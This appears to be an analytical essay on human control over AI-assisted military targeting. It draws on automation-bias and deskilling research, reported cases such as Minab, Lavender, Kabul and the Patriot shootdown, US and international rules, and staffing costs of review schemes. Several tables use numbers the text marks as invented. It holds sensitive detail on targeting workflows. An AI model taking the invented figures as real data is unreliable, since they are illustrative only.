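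Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested ten levels of automation on 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to choose which to eliminate before the boxes reached it. At random moments the automation handed control back to the students for a minute. Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer carried it out, and with fewer when the computer also helped with the planning.

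*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a similar task, complicates that rule. Having the computer carry out the plan helped most in normal operation, but it made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found much the same trade-off. As software took over more of a task, routine performance tended to improve (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but performance after the software failed tended to get worse (−0.34). The second correlation was −0.90 where the software went from analysing information to choosing an action, although at most six experiments contributed to that figure.

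Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are critics of this research, accept the meta-analysis's choice of studies as reasonable but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system. The software also fails differently in targeting. In the experiments, the automation stopped and the person knew to take over, whereas at Minab nothing stopped and staff received a finished recommendation with a false label in it. The results on recovery time therefore apply to targeting only loosely. The finding that people notice the facts but understand them less well seems much more relevant, because an approver's main task is to understand a file that someone else built.

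### Doctors who got used to AI

The best recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that points out possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software.

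The figures cover 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind and notes that the doctors were not randomly assigned to use the software. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. The effect is worth taking seriously because it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but one study in one country cannot establish its size.

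The doctors resemble imagery analysts more closely than the students with the coloured boxes do, because they were specialists doing their real jobs and had to spot something in a picture. But the study measured what doctors missed when their software was off. A targeting staff will usually have its software on, and the danger is that analysts will fail to notice when it is wrong. Doctors also tend to learn from a laboratory whether the tissue they removed was an adenoma, while an analyst may never find out what a building was, so lost skill is probably harder to notice in targeting.

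### Analysts who no longer build targets

An analyst who builds a target folder by hand has to choose between the quarry and the farm, but one who reviews an agent's folder receives the quarry already chosen, with coordinates and a fluent justification. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to defer too much. After two years of such reviews, the analyst may still perceive everything in the folder but have little idea what a good search would have found, and new analysts may never learn what one would find.

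Suppose analysts who build every file themselves catch half of the wrong ones before the files reach an approver, and that after a year of reviewing an agent's files instead, they catch 40 percent. That relative drop of about a fifth matches the one in the Polish clinics, but the other numbers are invented.

| Situation | Wrong files | Share caught | Wrong files that get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts build every file | 100 | 50% | 50 |
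| A good agent builds them | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| The same agent after a bad update | 200 | 40% | 120 |

The agent makes ordinary weeks safer despite the lost skill, which is a real argument for using it. The bad update causes most of the damage that follows it, since the analysts would have missed 100 wrong files even at their best, and the lost skill adds another 20. But staff who can no longer build a folder also can't switch the agent off and carry on while engineers repair it.

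### How long an approver has

If one person had approved all of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war, they would have had about 86 seconds for each, slightly less than the officer with the quarry file had.

| Who reviews 1,000 targets | Time for each |
|---|---|
| One approver, working 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 approvers, working 24 hours without a break | About 29 minutes |
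| 20 approvers, working eight hours each | Just under 10 minutes |
| One approver, working 24 hours, if 800 were reviewed earlier | About 7 minutes |

The figure of 800 is invented, but many of the targets had been prepared long before the war, so 86 seconds is a poor estimate of the attention each one received. Early preparation spreads the work over months and can allow a much better review, but the evidence can also go out of date, as it did at Minab. Early review also does not help with a target found on the morning of a strike.

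The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a real missile would have hit them at the end of it. There is usually no such deadline for striking a building on a target list. When approvers have little time to review one, it is mostly because a commander chose to strike many targets quickly. The commander could instead strike fewer targets or assign more reviewers.

The shortest review times reported from a recent war come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program said to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, officers often checked only that the target was a man, and they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten.

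The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. This denial contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender was for. The requirement for independent examination does not rule out 20-second reviews, because it does not show how long officers spent on each target. Nobody has published records that would settle the matter.

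At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. Checking that the target is a man would catch a mistake in which the program had picked a woman, but it would do nothing for a man who shared a fighter's name or had been given his old phone. (As described, Lavender was a scoring program, not a language-model agent.)

### Rotation, planted errors and manual steps

Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Three remedies seem worth trying in targeting.

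A command could rotate its analysts through manual work, for example by having each one build folders without the agent one day in ten. The staff would lose a tenth of its reviewing time, but it could immediately compare the manual folders with the agent's folders on the same sites and investigate the differences. However, the Polish doctors were still doing some examinations without AI, and their detection rate apparently fell anyway. A little manual work may not be enough, particularly if it consists of easy cases. Hawley similarly complains that simulators have trouble preparing people for the extreme situations in which someone has to step in. He wants crews to train on "tough cases", and the Defense Science Board recommended "unbriefed surprises".

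A command could also plant errors in the review queue to test whether officers catch them, as airport security does by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. A targeting staff might insert a file in which a clinic is still labeled as a military site, and see who objects. An approval rate alone doesn't show whether officers would catch such errors, because an officer who approves 98 percent of files may be careless, or 98 percent of the files may be good.

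If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 90 percent, so a command would need to run the test for months. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since reviewers who learn to spot the fakes will get better only at that. Ordinary code must make it impossible for a planted file to become an order to fire. The most useful experiment might be to vary the time allowed for review. If reviewers caught 20 percent of planted errors in ninety seconds and 70 percent in ten minutes, a commander would know how much the faster pace reduced error detection.

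The third remedy is to keep certain steps manual. In targeting, the step to protect is identification. The meta-analysis suggests letting software collect and analyse information while people choose the action, but that division can leave identification to the software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did choose the action, but the software had already classified the object, and once they accepted that classification, firing was the obvious choice. For a building, an agent could gather the images, records and websites, and an analyst could then write down what the building is and what evidence would change that answer.

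At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets this way would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Checking only the 200 oldest entries, as in the Minab example, would take about 13 people. The analyst would have to write an identification before seeing the agent's, because someone who has just read "headquarters" will look at the roof for antennas and may not notice the playground.

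## Where human control lies across the cases

An analyst who writes down what a building is before seeing the agent's answer makes that judgement independently. In several of the earlier cases, the judgement had already come from software or an old database entry. The table compares those cases. Its Agent Network row relies on an announcement, and its row on no-strike and civilian-harm checks describes what an agent could do, since no public account shows an agent performing these checks in a real operation.

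| Case | Step automated | Who decided before | Settled before approval now | What the approver sees | Can a wrong result still be caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFATDS | Screening fire missions and choosing weapons | Artillery staff, mission by mission | Target values and which missions stop for review | A recommended mission, or nothing | Yes, if the mission stops |
| Maven | Detecting objects, pairing them with weapons | Imagery analysts and weapons specialists | Which detections and options appear | A labelled image and ranked options | A wrong label often, a missing option rarely |
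| Agent Network | Scanning intelligence, drafting options | Analysts and planners | What is worth reporting | Options "within seconds" | Unknown |
| Sensor tasking | Choosing the next look | Collection managers | Which places have evidence | Selected pictures | Yes, if the file lists every look |
| Drone orchestrator | Turning a sentence into tasks | Drone operators | What vague words mean | A read-back | Before launch, or later if the link works |
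| COA-GPT | Drafting plans | Planning staff | Unit moves | A map and a simulated score | Usually, because planning leaves time |
| DASH tools | Producing attack options | Air battle managers | The target's identity and, with ranked lists, the order | The top of a long list | An invalid plan usually, a missing option rarely |
| No-strike and civilian-harm checks | Lookups and measurements | Trained analysts | What each building is for | A risk level | Only with evidence from outside the database |
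| Minab | Turning old entries into a strike list | Target developers | That the site was a naval facility | Not public | Yes, from the school's website, but nobody did |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classifying tracks and, in automatic mode, firing | Radar operators | That the track was a missile | A missile symbol | In about a minute, with little other information |

In nearly all the cases, someone could still refuse. The exceptions are artillery missions that proceed without stopping for human approval and Patriot's automatic mode, which fires unless a person intervenes. In the other cases, the approver kept the authority to refuse but lost some of the information or time for making the decision.

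More time could help an officer catch an error only if the error is visible on the screen. An officer with ten more minutes might spot that an infrared weapon had been chosen for a cloudy day, but more time with the quarry file would not reveal the farm, because the file omits it.

The earlier decision is also much easier to find and change in stored artillery guidance than in a language model's ranking.

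Readers cannot use the table to estimate how often any of this happens, since the Minab and Patriot cases were included because they went wrong. The table also omits the Kabul strike, in which people made every choice about what to look at.

### The case for final approval

US officials usually answer worries about targeting software by pointing to the end of the process. Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decisions. In the Department of War's announcement of Agent Network, Cameron Stanley said the agents keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Colonel Ohlund, who ran the DASH trials, likewise expects people to keep the final decisions. None of them sets out the full argument, but it needs something like these premises:

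1. A person controls a strike if that person can refuse it, and has enough information and time to find a reason to.
2. A commander who must answer for a strike will insist on enough information and time.
3. No strike goes ahead without such a commander's approval.

If all three are true, people control every strike, however much of the preparation software does.

The first premise is only the standard for a decision point, and critics of the official position can accept it. The third premise is roughly true of planned strikes on buildings, but it is false of a Patriot battery in automatic mode unless approval includes a commander's earlier decision to switch that mode on. Supporters can reasonably say that it does, but they then concede that the commander exercised control hours before the missile appeared, and therefore that the last step is not always the important one.

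The cases support the second premise least. The commanders in Kabul were answerable for the strike and had eight hours, yet they did not know that the car had stopped at an aid office. Accountability gives a commander a strong reason to resolve a doubt, but it helps much less when nobody has raised one. Software may make doubts rarer through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" for this reason.

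The best reply to the argument that a prepared package takes control away from a commander is that this would have been true long before language models. Staffs have always handed commanders such packages, as they did for General Woodward in Libya. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told the legal researcher Merel Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

That is right about the commander, but the people who prepare the package can also stop a wrong target. If eight people handle each target and each independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing that it is wrong and stopping it, together they stop 34 percent of the wrong targets. If software replaces six of them, the other two stop about 10 percent. The software would then have to produce about a quarter fewer wrong targets than the old staff did to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

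An agent might well manage that. People who build targets make many mistakes, and engineers can test an agent, unlike a human officer, on thousands of old files. A commander who knew that an agent misidentified one building in 500, and which kinds it misidentified more often, could sensibly approve its files without repeating the work. This would largely repair the second premise, but the Pentagon has published no such error rate for Maven or Agent Network.

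### The case for distributed control

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, makes the opposing case. She attended targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty military practitioners, and she argues that the debate about autonomous weapons concentrates too much on the moment of attack. Her argument, with the last step made explicit, is roughly this:

1. People exercise control at many steps of targeting, and final approval is only one of them.
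2. A decision at one step limits what people at later steps can decide.
3. When software takes over an early step, people may stop exercising judgement there.
4. The final approver often cannot make up the loss, because that person sees only what the earlier steps pass on.

Automating the earlier steps can therefore empty the final approval, even though a commander still gives it.

The first premise has a lot of support. In a NATO operation, the alliance's council approves broad sets of targets before the targeting cycle starts. Analysts may then spend months working out how an enemy system fits together and which parts matter. Several staffs review a target before advisers present it to the commander at the coordination board. Ekelhof compares focusing the debate on firing the weapon to assembling a jigsaw puzzle "while staring only at one corner".

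CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, similarly concluded from recent battlefield experience that human control over the "trigger pull" would not adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons. It proposed safeguards across targeting, policy and testing.

Minab supports the second premise, because all the work after the false entry was about attacking a naval facility. But people later in the process can still question an early decision. A commander can ask for vetting, and an approver can order another drone pass. Whether the fourth premise holds also depends on how the system is designed. An approver who sees four observations, two of them without the suspicious sign, can do much of what the missing analyst would have done.

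The third premise is the weakest, because judgement may move to another person or an earlier stage. Artillery staffs exercised real control when they wrote the guidance for AFATDS. Ekelhof accepts this, and thinks that software changes people's tasks without simply replacing them and that a better picture of the battlefield might increase their control. If an agent had found the 2019 note about the school, it would have given the Minab approver a reason to refuse that no person had given.

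She also warned that software that only labels data could influence targeting as much as a weapon, because it affects what people see and how they understand it. She was writing about image recognition, before language models could draft a target file. Her warning is more relevant now that an agent can decide which reports to keep.

Distributed control can also justify fewer checks at the end. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations if the state follows steps like NATO's and people make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. Anyone who counts early decisions as control has to take this argument seriously, but it holds only if those decisions still fit the situation when the weapon fires.

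The strongest objection is that when a dozen people and two programs share control, everyone involved can blame someone or something else after a mistake, as Palantir and the officials did after Minab. Ekelhof acknowledges that responsibility could move to superiors or developers, or that accountability could disappear. Supporters can reply that control can be shared without dividing the commander's responsibility. An analyst can be responsible for an identification while the commander remains responsible for the strike.

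(Patriot is not a fair test of her argument. She leaves self-defence out of it, because nobody runs a full targeting process against an incoming missile.)

Final approval is therefore worth keeping, because it makes clear who must answer for a strike. But it explains poorly how wrong targets get through, and Ekelhof's account fits Minab and Kabul much better. She concludes only that automation can make this last step a formality, and that whether it does depends on who still looks at new evidence before the strike.

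### What the rules cover

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers an attack drone that picks its own target, but generally not a program that ranks targets on a headquarters computer. An agent could therefore write the entire file for a strike without the directive applying to it, provided a person approved the strike and an ordinary aircraft carried it out.

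The 2023 version was still current in mid-2026, and the phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The term "autonomous weapons" also remains in dispute, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Congress may close part of the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls this a start.

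The Senate committee's version, which covers autonomous weapons and military AI, would require ways for people to intervene and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which might eventually supply the error rates missing from many of these cases. However, the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon office that would have to check the systems under realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

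Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate text under discussion was still the committee's version. Either provision could still change or be dropped.

International law also covers earlier stages of the process. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Anyone carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, although customary law contains similar duties.

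The word "plan" supports the distributed view, because a planner can breach the duty before a commander sees the file. An agent cannot owe a legal duty, so when it drafts the plan, the duty to verify stays with the people using it. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), institute researcher Marta Bo argues that if planners fed outdated data into an AI platform, their failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. She adds that such a breach is not automatically a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of one.

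Bo assumed that these platforms can flag old data. Bloomberg's later account suggests that Maven gained at least some of that ability only after the strike. This weakens her criticism of the settings, but planners have even more reason to check the age of the data themselves when their software cannot flag it.

The words "feasible" and "apparent" in Article 57 leave a lot open. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a planner with 1,000 targets to finish may say that a half-hour check of each was not feasible, even though a commander chose the number of targets. Nobody has to call off an attack until a mistake becomes apparent, and if an agent has dropped the only report that contradicts the file, the mistake may never become apparent to anyone.

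The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has recommended that militaries conduct reviews after operations that use AI, and that they retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. These recommendations can apply to software that only supports decisions as well as to weapons. A 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, argued that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how militaries operate.

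Diplomats have mostly discussed weapons. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations transcript, 2026). The text defines lethal autonomous weapons systems (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). A treaty limited to such weapons would probably not cover a program that prepares files for a person to approve.

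Even that treaty is some way off. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended in Geneva on 21 November. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

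Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news report.

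The United States and China had also stayed out of a broader effort in February, when about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI backed a declaration on how to govern the use of AI in war, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

### If an earlier finding were false

A command cannot tell from any of these rules whether its own approvals work. It would help to ask, for each finding that a strike depends on, who would discover the error if the finding were false, from what evidence, and how quickly.

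Suppose an agent finishes a target package at 20:00 for a 02:00 strike on a building where, according to the file, the enemy repairs drones. Three people will have signed the package by 23:00, when an officer will spend five minutes on it.

| Finding | Who would discover that it was false | From what evidence | In what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinates match the building in the picture | The unit flying the mission | Its own maps and imagery | An hour, before take-off |
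| No place on the no-strike list is within 300 metres | A collateral damage analyst | Today's list | Ten minutes |
| The building is empty at night | A drone crew | Live video from midnight | Two hours, if somebody goes in or out |
| The building is a drone workshop | Nobody. The second analyst reads only the agent's summary | Nothing new | After the strike, if ever |
| No report suggests another use | Nobody. The file omits the reports that the agent dropped | The agent's search log | Minutes, if anyone opened it |

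The package is strong on the coordinates and the list, but weak on what the building is. The three signatures make this easy to miss, because none of the signers has looked for new evidence about the building's use. The command could give the second analyst the address without the agent's summary and ask what is there. That might take half an hour, and the officer won't read the file for another three hours. Somebody could also check the log for dropped reports. If one mentions a furniture maker renting the ground floor, the officer would know to ask about it, which the original file gave no reason to do.

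The last row matters because a list of the findings in a file will never include the farm that an agent left out. The test therefore has to treat "nothing contradicts this" as a finding too. For the same reason, the agent that built the file should not write the list alone.

A warning about an error also has to reach the people planning the strike, and the 2019 note about Minab never did. Any account of who could discover an error should therefore include how that person would reach the approver. That person may also be too busy to find errors, which a command can test by planting a few and seeing whether they are caught.

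Failing the test does not necessarily rule out a strike. When a Patriot crew faces what looks like a missile, there may be no way for anyone to discover a mistake within a minute, and a commander might still decide to fire. With the test, the commander at least knows which finding is being taken on trust.

### What approval at several steps would cost

Suppose a command receives 300 packages a day and three of them misidentify the target. The final approver spends four minutes on each package and catches none of the three, because the files contain no sign of the errors. An analyst who identifies a target from new evidence takes 30 minutes and catches half of the errors. A separate check of the weapon and the expected civilian harm takes ten minutes. These numbers are invented for comparison.

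| Arrangement | Staff time per day | People on eight-hour shifts | Time per package | Misidentified targets caught, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final approval only | 20 hours | 3 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Final approval, plus fresh identification of a random 5 percent | 27.5 hours | 4 | 34 minutes for 15 packages, 4 for the rest | Under 0.1 |
| Final approval, plus fresh identification of the 60 weakest entries | 50 hours | 7 | 34 minutes for 60 packages, 4 for the rest | 1.2 |
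| Separate approval of identification, weapon and harm, and strike | 220 hours | 28 | 44 minutes | 1.5 |

Checking the weakest entries looks like the most efficient option, but the figure of 1.2 assumes that those 60 contain 80 percent of the errors. A seven-year-old picture is easy to recognise as weak evidence, but a claim that a chatbot made up yesterday may look fresh and well sourced, so this check would miss it.

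The random sample catches almost no wrong packages on any given day, but over a month it covers 450 packages and should expose about two wrong ones. That would give the command a first rough estimate of how often its files are wrong, which would help it decide whether the arrangements that need more resources are worth using.

Twenty-eight people is few compared with the more than 2,000 staff who supported the targeting cell of 2003. A command that saves so much labour with Maven could assign some of it to identification, though finding the people may be harder than paying for them. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then in charge of Project Maven, told Ekelhof that the supply of targeting staff "will never equal the demand".

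The opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus proposes a different safeguard, a "civilian stop rule" under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the software in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. The rule needs few staff on an ordinary day. After a strike like Minab, it could create a lot of extra work, because analysts would have to go back to building targets by hand and might be out of practice. It also takes effect only after people have died, so it cannot replace a check before the strike.

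The extra delay matters much less for planned targets. The US Air Force schedules them at least three days ahead, so 44 minutes of review need not postpone a strike. If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, there is time only for the final approval. A commander could approve a narrow class of such targets beforehand, such as launchers on open roads well away from houses, and require all three approvals for any building.
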